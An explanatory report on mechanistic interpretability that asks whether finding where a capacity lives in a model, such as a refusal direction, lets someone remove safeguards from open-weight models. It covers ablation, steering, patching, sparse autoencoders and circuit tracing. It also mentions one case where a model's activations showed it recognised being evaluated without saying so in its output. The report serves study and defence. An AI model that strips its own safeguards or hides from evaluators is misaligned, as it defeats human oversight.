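# Locating and Altering Capacities Inside AI Models: Whether Interpretability Enables Malicious Tampering

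## What counts as a region inside an AI model?

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers design the procedure that trains a network, but they do not write the rules that the trained network follows, and they mostly cannot work out those rules by inspecting it. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the field, tries to explain a network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe its safety purpose as evaluating, predicting and controlling what models do.

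If researchers can find the part of a model that a behaviour depends on, someone can suppress or rewrite that part, much as damage to one area of the brain can take away speech and spare most other abilities. A developer could use this to remove a dangerous ability, or a malicious user to remove a safeguard. How worrying this is depends a good deal on what counts as a "part" or "region" of a model, and the brain is only a rough guide to that.

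### One sentence through a transformer

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, which researchers call neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. Each connection between units has a strength, or weight. During training, the network processes large numbers of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the output when it is wrong (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Most leading models use an arrangement of layers called the transformer. A language model of this type learns mainly by predicting the next piece of a text.

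In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin".

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists start the residual stream, a list of numbers at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers per position. At the start, the list at "Dallas" encodes little more than which token is there.

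Each layer then does two things. Its attention part moves information between positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes an attention layer as a set of "heads" that work in parallel, each copying information from one token's stream into another's. This is how information about Dallas can reach the final word, "is", where the model makes its prediction. In models of this kind, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole sentence.

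The feed-forward part of the layer contains the neurons and works on each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple function, which in the original transformer turns negative sums into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its own fixed pattern of numbers back into the stream, in proportion to that activation. Elhage and colleagues say such a layer usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers at each position. At that ratio, a model with the dimensions above would have about 16,000 neurons per layer and half a million in total.

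Apart from a rescaling step, layer *k* changes the stream *h* by plain addition:

hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + aₖ + mₖ

Here *a* is what the attention part adds and *m* is what the feed-forward part adds. After the last layer, the stream is the original list plus everything the layers added. A final table of weights turns the list at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a high-scoring token, here "Austin", appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

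Lindsey and colleagues found that activity representing Dallas triggered activity representing Texas, which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin", although a more direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin also operated. Suppressing the Dallas activity reduced the Texas activity, and replacing the Texas activity with its California counterpart made the model answer "Sacramento". These are selected successes, since the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the sentences the team tried. Still, it is fair to conclude that the model used a "Texas" step. It is less clear what that step was and whether it had a location.

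### Weights and activations

The Texas activity existed only while the model was processing that sentence, because a model computes its activations afresh for each input and they are gone when the run ends. The weights stay the same whether the input is a question about Dallas or a request for a recipe, and they determine which activations each input produces.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that a network's mechanisms lie in its weights, and that activations are what those mechanisms operate on. It adds that the field has mostly studied activations and paid little attention to how the weights compute them. This matters for tampering because changing activations requires intervening every time the model runs (researchers call this steering when it consists of adding a chosen pattern), whereas someone can change the weights once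 and every later copy of the file will carry the change.

### Four candidates for a region

The closest thing to a region in a model is a whole layer, or a component such as an attention head, because it has a fixed location and an experimenter can switch it off. But it is often too large or too small to match a single capacity. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single heads contribute to several unrelated tasks and that some representations spread across several layers. They conclude that networks do not divide naturally into their architectural components.

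A set of neurons in a model can also be located by listing its members, but those neurons have no meaningful spatial neighbours. In the brain, neurons that sit close together often respond to similar things. In a standard transformer, position within a layer has no such significance, and swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their weights, leaves the output unchanged. In *TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024), brain-like clusters appeared only after a language model was given an explicit two-dimensional layout and rewarded for similarity between neighbours. *Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) did something similar by restricting which units could interact. Its model averaged 75.3 on a standard set of language tests, against 76.9 for a matching model without the layout. A network can therefore have a spatial layout with a small loss in performance, but nothing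 in ordinary training encourages one to form.

A direction is a fixed pattern across many activations, such as up a little in the first number, down a lot in the second, and so on through all 4,096. To measure how strongly a direction is present, researchers multiply each number in the stream by the matching number in the pattern and add up the results. Adding the pattern to the stream strengthens the concept it represents, and subtracting it weakens that concept. The linear representation hypothesis is that models represent concepts as directions. Barez and colleagues consider it a useful approximation that holds in some settings but has well-documented counterexamples.

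Of the candidates, directions are the least like places. Elhage and colleagues observed that rotating the entire residual stream, together with all the weights that interact with it, would not change the model's behavior, so generally no single one of the 4,096 numbers holds "Texas". Neurons in the feed-forward part are different because the simple function acts on each of them separately, which makes it at least possible for a single neuron to mean something by itself.

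The last candidate is a set of weights. Each weight has a location in the model file and persists between runs, so a permanent alteration must change the weights, whichever unit the researcher started from. But the weights behind one behaviour may be spread across many layers and contribute to other behaviours as well.

The brain comparison is therefore safest when it concerns function, meaning what is lost when something is removed. It is much weaker as a claim about anatomy. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues for a functional parallel between models and brains but concedes that the interactions between brain regions have no direct counterpart in a transformer.

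### Why one neuron responds to several things

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they have more than one function, which makes single neurons less convenient as regions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites a neuron in an image model that responded to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. Switching it off could affect how the model handles both animals and cars.

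The leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored in small artificial networks. A feature is a property of the input, such as "mentions a dog" or "is in French", and a network may need to represent far more features than it has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) treats this as a pigeonhole problem, since there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own. Sharing neurons is tolerable because only a few features are present at any one time.

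*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a single number stores two features. The number is +1 when the text mentions a dog, −1 when the text is in French, and 0 when neither is true. A later step that uses only positive values can detect the dog feature, and one that uses only negative values can detect the French feature. The scheme fails when both are true, because they cancel to 0, the same value as when neither is true. If each feature independently occurs in one input out of a hundred, both occur together in one out of ten thousand, so the network can store the second feature in the same number with very few errors.

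With longer lists of numbers, features become directions, and once there are more directions than dimensions they cannot all be at right angles. Removing one will then disturb others to some extent. How much? A classical bound that Shi and colleagues quote states that among *d* directions of equal length in *m* dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least

√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

on a scale from 0, for right angles, to 1, for directions along the same line. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions this comes to about 0.016, which is small. The figure is only a floor, and a trained network may pack its features much less tidily, with related concepts presumably closer together than unrelated ones. But crowding alone does not rule out a fairly clean removal.

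Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models, and polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Shi and colleagues describe two features that each have their own neuron. Rotating this arrangement by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, although the two feature directions remain at right angles and no information is lost. Deleting a neuron would then damage both features, while removing one direction would leave the other feature intact. Whether an alteration looks selective can therefore depend on whether it targets a neuron or a direction.

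### How a model learns to decline

Learning to predict text does not by itself produce an assistant that refuses harmful requests, so developers add this behaviour by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Here the examples include harmful requests paired with refusals, and the training adjusts the same weights that hold everything the model learned before.

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to a request for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model refuses because the mixture gives off a toxic gas, though it will write an advertisement for either product alone. Across many such requests, the team found that features for particular kinds of harm fed into more general "harmful request" features, which triggered the refusal. When they searched for features using only data from the first stage of training, they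 found very few related to refusal. They suggest that the model learns many separate concepts of harm in the first stage, and that fine-tuning then links these to each other and to refusal.

If that is right, refusal is a late addition that leaves the underlying knowledge in place. The bleach example also suggests this, since a model that had lost the relevant chemistry would have no grounds for declining. But recognising a dangerous topic takes less knowledge than giving competent help with it, so a refusal doesn't prove that the model could give detailed instructions.

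A model can also become less likely to refuse harmful requests while still representing them as harmful. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 models after further fine-tuning on harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. Yet a simple linear test on the activations could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. This suggests that refusal is something separate that a researcher might hope to locate. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that controls refusal need not be the only or complete way the model represents it.

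### Who can reach the numbers

These regions matter for tampering only if someone can access the model's weights or activations. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that accepts text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. An open-weight model comes with its complete weights, a full description of its architecture and enough code to run it. Users of a closed model can try to get around its refusals with clever wording, but they cannot subtract a direction from its residual stream because the model runs on a company's servers. Anyone with a downloaded copy of an open-weight model and adequate hardware can read every activation and overwrite any weight.

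A customer can influence a model's weights without seeing them if the company fine-tunes the model on data the customer supplies. Company staff have access that customers lack. Who has which kind of access in practice needs separate treatment.

Release is also hard to undo. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists powers a company has while it hosts a model, such as monitoring use, revoking access and updating safeguards, and notes that the company loses them over any downloaded copy. The paper also counts reproducible research and independent auditing among the benefits of open weights, on which much interpretability work depends.

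Whether interpretability enables malicious tampering depends on three separate questions: whether researchers can find the part of a model that a behaviour depends on, whether anyone can alter that part without wrecking the rest of the model, and whether doing so would help someone cause harm. Finding the part does not guarantee that anyone can alter it cleanly, since Barez and colleagues stress that even a mechanism confirmed by experiment may not give reliable control over the behaviour. Even a clean alteration gains an attacker little if ordinary fine-tuning would have produced the same result with no understanding of the model's insides, or if the model could not provide anything dangerous even after it stopped refusing.

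## How do researchers find the parts that a behaviour depends on?

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches. Researchers can start from a concept, such as "this text is in French", and look for the part of the model that corresponds to it, or they can split the model into pieces and then work out what each piece does.

Researchers can easily mistake a part that is active during a behaviour for a part that the behaviour needs. A car's speedometer needle rises whenever the car speeds up, but removing the needle does not slow the car. Similarly, removing a part of a model that the behaviour does not need would achieve nothing, whether the aim was to make the model safer or more dangerous. The methods below differ mainly in how well they distinguish the parts a behaviour needs from those that are only active during it.

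### Comparing two sets of inputs

The simplest method needs two sets of texts that differ, as far as possible, only in the concept of interest. Suppose set A contains French sentences and set B their English translations. The researcher runs the model on every sentence, records the residual stream at one layer and position, and averages the recordings within each set. Subtracting one average from the other gives the difference of means:

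r = mean(A) − mean(B)

In a stream with two numbers instead of 4,096, French text might average (4, 3) and English text (1, −1). The difference is r = (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction but has length 1.

To remove the concept from an activation x, the researcher first measures how much of u it contains. The multiply-and-add calculation from the previous section does this; it is called the dot product and written u·x. The researcher then subtracts that amount of u:

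x' = x − u(u·x)

For a French sentence at (5, 5), the dot product is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which contains none of u. Steering uses the same comparison differently, by adding the whole difference to whatever is there:

x' = x + r

| Activation | Before | Amount of u | After removing u | After adding r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One French sentence | (5, 5) | 7 | (0.8, −0.6) | (8, 9) |
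| French average | (4, 3) | 4.8 | (1.12, −0.84) | (7, 7) |
| English average | (1, −1) | −0.2 | (1.12, −0.84) | (4, 3) |

Steering moves every activation by the same distance, 5. Removal moves the French sentence by 7 and the English average by only 0.2, because the English average had almost none of u. Someone can therefore delete a concept from a model while barely changing the activations for inputs that lack it.

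How far removing u moves the English average depends on where the two averages lie. If French averaged (7, 7) and English (4, 3), r would be the same, but removing u would move the English average by 4.8. Removal also makes the two averages coincide, because they differ only along u. Individual sentences can still differ, though, and the model may also represent French in other directions.

The subtraction alone shows only that the activations differ. If the French sentences came from newspapers and the English ones from recipes, r would mix language with topic. Researchers can test whether the model depends on the direction by removing u. If the model then loses its French but little else, it probably relied on that direction. Steering is weaker evidence that the model needs the direction, since adding r might produce French even if the model normally produces it another way. The refusal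 direction, covered in its own section, comes from a comparison of this kind.

### Training a probe

A linear probe starts from the same labelled activations, but the researcher trains a small classifier on them instead of averaging. The classifier computes

p = σ(w·x + b)

where w holds one weight for each number in the stream, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for French and low for English. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences. The method yields a direction, w, and an accuracy.

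High accuracy shows that a weighted sum can extract the information from that layer, but not that any later layer uses it. This is why Sharkey and colleagues describe probes as detecting correlations, not causal variables. For example, a probe for harmfulness would have missed the weakened refusals of the fine-tuned models in the previous section, because those models still represented harmful requests as harmful.

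The best way to detect a concept may differ from the best way to control it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in open-weight models by what made them fire and what they contributed to the output. Steering the models with these neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, but classifiers trained on labelled examples were usually better at detecting harmful text.

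### Patching one run into another

To learn whether a model uses a part, a researcher has to interfere with that part. Activation patching does this by copying an activation from one run of the model into another. Causal tracing, a version of activation patching, takes three runs. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates them with the sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of".

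1. In the clean run, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The software saves the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the input is still noisy, but the software overwrites the activation at one layer and position with the saved clean one. The remaining layers then compute as usual.

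The tracing effect is the recovery in probability:

effect = p(restored) − p(corrupted)

Dividing this by p(clean) − p(corrupted) puts it on a scale from 0, for no recovery, to 1, for full recovery. If restoring one activation raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.5, the score would be 0.499 / 0.922, or about 0.54. Repeating the third run for every layer and position maps where the model carries the information.

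The results are less precise than this description suggests, because in practice researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once. Hase and colleagues restored ten layers for the Space Needle example and five by default. Across 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, the strongest effects appeared at quite different depths, and their location did not predict which layer was best to edit.

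A textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), interprets a score near 1 as showing that the restored part is sufficient to carry the information, which is different from being necessary. Suppose a model has two routes to "Seattle", each strong enough alone. Restoring either route would score close to 1, but removing either one from a clean run would not change the answer, because the other would still produce it. To test whether a part is necessary, the researcher has to start from the clean run and insert a corrupted activation. This reversed test is more relevant to tampering, since a permanent ablation also removes something from a working model.

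What to insert is a harder choice than it looks. An activation of zero, or one full of noise, may put the model in a state that no real text produces, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) warns that this can undermine the whole analysis. An activation from another real sentence is safer. The *Primer* also describes patching along a single direction, which leaves everything else in the activation alone. If y is the activation from the other sentence, the formula becomes

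x' = x + u(u·y − u·x)

With the English average as y, the French sentence at (5, 5) moves to (0.68, −0.76). Its component along u is now −0.2, which is typical of English, whereas plain removal would have made it zero.

A patching experiment establishes that a particular replacement changed a particular score on particular inputs. Finding out whether the model needs the part in general takes many more experiments, so the textbook's claim that patching supports "definitive causal claims" is somewhat too strong. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied how they corrupted the input and scored the output, and found that these choices could lead to quite different conclusions about which components mattered.

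### Estimating the effect with gradients

Exact patching is slow because every component requires its own run. In a model with half a million neurons, like the 32-layer example in the previous section, testing each neuron at each position of a ten-token sentence would take about five million runs.

Attribution patching replaces most of this work with an estimate. The gradient ∂m/∂a measures how fast some score m, such as the model's preference for "Seattle", would change if an activation a changed slightly. The software that trains neural networks can compute this for every activation in a single backward pass through the model. The estimated effect of patching a clean value into a corrupted run is then

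effect ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) × ∂m/∂a

Two ordinary runs and one backward pass therefore give an estimated effect for every neuron at every position. The estimate can be wrong when the score m does not change linearly with the activation a. Suppose a is 1 in the corrupted run and 5 in the clean run, and the score rises only when a is above 2, so that m = max(0, a − 2). The slope at a = 1 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, but changing a from 1 to 5 would raise the score by 3.

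*Agentic Large Language Models* treats the estimates as hypotheses and later checks the most promising ones with exact patching. This removes false positives but misses any part like the one in the example, which would never have made the shortlist.

### Building a dictionary of features

Patching and gradients can rank a model's components, but they do not explain what the components represent, and a probe requires the researcher to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder is meant to discover the concepts by itself. It is a second, smaller network that a researcher trains on a large collection of the model's activations:

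z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line turns an activation x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero. The second line uses the few active entries to build x̂, a copy of x. Each entry in z has its own direction in the stream, stored in W_dec, and the hope is that each direction is one feature in the sense of the previous section. Standard training minimises

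‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

where the first term penalises a bad copy, the second penalises heavy use of the list, and λ sets the balance. The inputs are unlabelled activations and the output is a dictionary of directions. People or language models then label each direction by looking at the texts that activate it most.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these dictionaries recover known features, using artificial activations built from 3,200 features packed into 100 dimensions. In the more realistic version of the test, where some features were far more common than others, all four designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Real networks may arrange their features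 less haphazardly than this test did, but the result is still discouraging for anyone looking for a dangerous ability, which presumably shows up in very little ordinary text.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on two open-weight language models, some fully and others with some components kept at or near random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 in a test of targeted editing. Fully trained autoencoders may still have learned something real, but high scores on these tests cannot show that they have.

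A direction can match a concept almost perfectly and still be useless for changing a model's behaviour. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) took dictionary entries that closely matched known features in small artificial models, then suppressed and amplified them. In a well-trained autoencoder, 9% of the matches were inert because the entry never became active when the feature was present. In a deliberately poor autoencoder, 77% were inert. The same test on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, an old and tiny language model, found 14%. These are small experiments by one independent researcher, and the percentages may not hold for large models, but any claimed location ought to pass the same test.

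### Tracing a circuit

A dictionary only lists parts, so researchers use circuit tracing, the method behind the Dallas example, to find how one part leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the full procedure.

Researchers begin by training a transcoder. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that a transcoder imitates what a feed-forward layer does to its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.

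Next they replace the model's feed-forward layers with the transcoder. The resulting "replacement model" is easier to read, but it doesn't always behave like the original. The best one for a small 18-layer test model matched the original's next token only half the time, on prompts selected to exclude the easiest cases. So for each prompt they study, they add back the transcoder's errors as an unexplained error term and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The output then matches the original exactly, although the steps that produce it may still differ.

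With attention fixed, features influence each other by simple addition. An active feature s contributes to a later feature t the amount

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

which is its activation times the strength of the connection. A feature with activation 2 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1. The full set of contributions forms an attribution graph, running from the words of the prompt to the predicted token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the team prunes the graph. Pruning usually removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explained.

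One of their prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". The graph had three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path went through features for producing that word's first letter.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. To test it, the researchers suppress features in the real model and measure the effect on features downstream. The graphs' predicted influences had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after the intervention and much worse many layers later. The tests on individual case studies were also fairly lenient, because Ameisen and colleagues typically altered several features together, at whichever layer gave the largest effect.

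Other researchers have since adopted the method. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applied it to an open-weight Google model that accepts images. Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, reports that several groups have re-implemented attribution graphs. These graphs are probably the most detailed account available of how a model gets from a prompt to an answer.

Attribution graphs also have large gaps, which Ameisen and colleagues document at length. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, a graph cannot explain them. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain some of how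 attention patterns form.

Error terms can completely hide the part of the computation that researchers are looking for. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a harmful request written with scrambled spelling, but the team could not trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the activity on the scrambled words fell into the error terms. Transcoders copy the model worst on unusual inputs, which are also a common way of attacking safeguards.

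A graph that includes only active features also leaves out features that matter because they are inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar people and topics normally suppress "can't answer" features. This suppression is part of the reason the model answers at all.

Features may also be much narrower than the behaviour of interest. The team wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" and found no feature active in all twelve. Larger dictionaries tended to split concepts more finely. Anyone who wanted to stop the model from using the word would presumably have to find and disable many related features, with no guarantee of having found them all.

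### The argument over neurons

Researchers developed autoencoders and transcoders because individual neurons seemed to mix too many unrelated jobs to study directly. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped to establish that view, argued that it was mostly mistaken. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that a famous image-model neuron that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape they share. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model, that about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as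 one job.

In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons that are active at a given moment are therefore not needed at that moment. But the set of weak neurons changes with every input, so the result does not mean that 92% of the neurons could be removed permanently. The 2.9% figure is also an average over ordinary text, which could hide serious damage to a rare ability.

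The result may look less tidy in bigger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to be kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many for each token.

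For tampering, whether a capacity depends on only a few neurons matters more than whether those neurons are readable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that individual neurons seldom contribute two unrelated concepts at once, which supports Cammarata. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent something related to the fact. A researcher may therefore be able to interpret every neuron involved in a capacity but be unable to disable it by removing just one.

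Other researchers doubt that the field has come as far as the essay implies. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers that idea little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work. Such a percentage seems hard to measure precisely, but nobody in the dispute has produced anything close to a complete map of a leading model.

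### The largest models

The companies that build the largest models have partly stopped trying to reverse-engineer them completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific safety problems directly. Anthropic's team, which developed circuit tracing, described a similar change a year later. Its long-term aim had been to decompose models fully into interpretable components, but Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that present-day safety work has become more urgent, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

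Much of the newer work therefore tries to read what a model is representing without first mapping the mechanisms that produce it. The Jacobian lens uses averaged gradients to identify the concepts present at a model's middle layers. Some positions in the text contribute very noisy gradients. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version of the lens that gets more reliable readings, mostly by discarding those gradients.

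In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in plain English and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being evaluated, although this did not appear in its output. The training rewards descriptions for allowing a good reconstruction, not directly for being true, so the team checked its findings with independent methods.

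Tools that describe a model's activations in words are more useful for monitoring the model than for altering it, because a description of an activation does not identify the weights that produced it or show whether the behaviour would continue without them. To find that out, a researcher still has to intervene on the model, for example by patching or ablation, which requires access to its internals.

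## How far does the comparison with brain lesions hold?

Neurologists were learning from brain damage long before anyone could deliberately alter a neural network. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca described a patient with what doctors now call aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. The man had lost nearly all speech but still seemed to understand other people. After he died, Broca found damage in his left frontal lobe and concluded that speech depended on that area. Researchers who study lesions still infer what a damaged area did from what the patient lost.

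A brain scan shows which areas are active during a task, but an active area may not be necessary for the task. Damage is better evidence because it reveals which functions the remaining tissue cannot take over, as Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*. They cite studies in which the location of the damage alone accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the severity of long-term aphasia.

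### Why one deficit is weak evidence

Suppose a stroke leaves someone unable to follow long sentences but still able to name objects. The damaged area might be specialised for sentences, or long sentences might be harder, so that damage almost anywhere would affect them first. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a second patient, with damage somewhere else, who can follow long sentences but cannot name objects. Together, the two cases are called a double dissociation. Difficulty cannot explain both, since long sentences would have to be harder than naming for one patient and easier for the other.

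Even a double dissociation does not prove that each ability has its own module. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) reviews some of the evidence from early artificial networks. In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice damaged a small network and got errors like those of people with deep dyslexia, who may read a word as another with a related meaning. In 1993 David Plaut and Shallice showed that graded damage could produce a double dissociation in a network with no separate modules.

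This limits what a scientist can conclude more than what a tamperer can do. Someone who wants to remove an ability needs the loss to be selective, whether or not the ability had its own module. A single deficit is a problem for both, because it may be the first sign of general damage.

### The search for a language network

Damage confined to the brain's language areas can leave arithmetic, general reasoning and theory of mind (working out what other people believe) largely intact. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked for similar specialisation in language models with a test neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. Each model read 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words. They recorded the activations after every layer and selected the units (here, single numbers in the residual stream) that were most reliably higher for real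 sentences than for made-up words.

The researchers then set the selected units to zero in ten models. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072 of these units, so 0.125% of them is about 164. Removing that share lowered scores on three sets of language tests, with an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for removing the same number of random units. With 1% removed, models that had continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog" produced strings such as "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". After random removals they still finished the sentence, although one wrote "lamb" instead of "dog".

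So it matters which units the researcher removes, not only how many. But this still falls well short of a double dissociation. AlKhamissi and colleagues concede that a model without its language units cannot understand any question put to it in words, so it fails every task, whereas many people with aphasia can still do some. They also looked for units specialised for demanding reasoning and for theory of mind, and found the expected pattern in only three of ten models for the first and four for the second.

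*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports a similar contrast for grammar. Removing "key" neurons for a word class changed the class label in 22% of cases for nouns and 59% for adjectives, against less than 5% for random neurons. Those figures do not show whether removing the noun neurons would also affect verbs.

### Damage caused by the method itself

Setting an activation to zero can put a model in a state that no real text produces. Suppose a unit averages 48 for made-up words and 52 for sentences. The difference of 4 carries the information about which kind of text the model is reading, but zeroing shifts the unit by about 50. Setting the unit to its overall average of 50 would remove the same information while shifting it by only about 2. If performance collapses after zeroing, the cause may be the lost information or the strange value, and the experiment cannot show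 which, as Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*

Hanna and colleagues apply this objection to the "language network". Some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and storing their values less precisely can ruin a model. They argue that a method based on activation differences tends to select these outliers, so the damage may not be evidence of anything specific to language.

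The objection is plausible but not decisive. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a statistic that divides each difference by its variability, so size alone would not get a unit selected. But their random control does not rule the objection out, because they drew the random units from those left after selection, which kept any selected outliers out of the comparison group. A better control would match the two groups for size or replace each unit's activation with its average.

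In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used stricter controls on 11 language models and 5 models that also accept images. They located theory-of-mind units by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, and mathematics units by comparing hard sums with easy ones. They then zeroed the most active 1% of units, the least active 1% or a random 1%.

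Removing the most active units did not lower scores significantly more than the controls did. On one mathematics test, removing the *least* active units did the most harm. On all three theory-of-mind tests, removing the mathematics units did more harm than removing the theory-of-mind units. High activity was clearly a poor indicator of which units mattered for these models' performance. The models may still have specialised units that the search missed, since it used only ten stories of each kind.

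### A double dissociation in larger models

The best evidence for separable abilities comes from researchers who chose neurons by their estimated effect on the model's answer. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) applied attribution patching, the gradient method from the previous section, to 46 tasks in six open-weight models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they replaced the activations of the top 0.1% of neurons with those from a version of the question with a different answer. They then measured how much this damaged performance on every other task.

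| Neurons located with a task in | Drop in accuracy on other tasks in that domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

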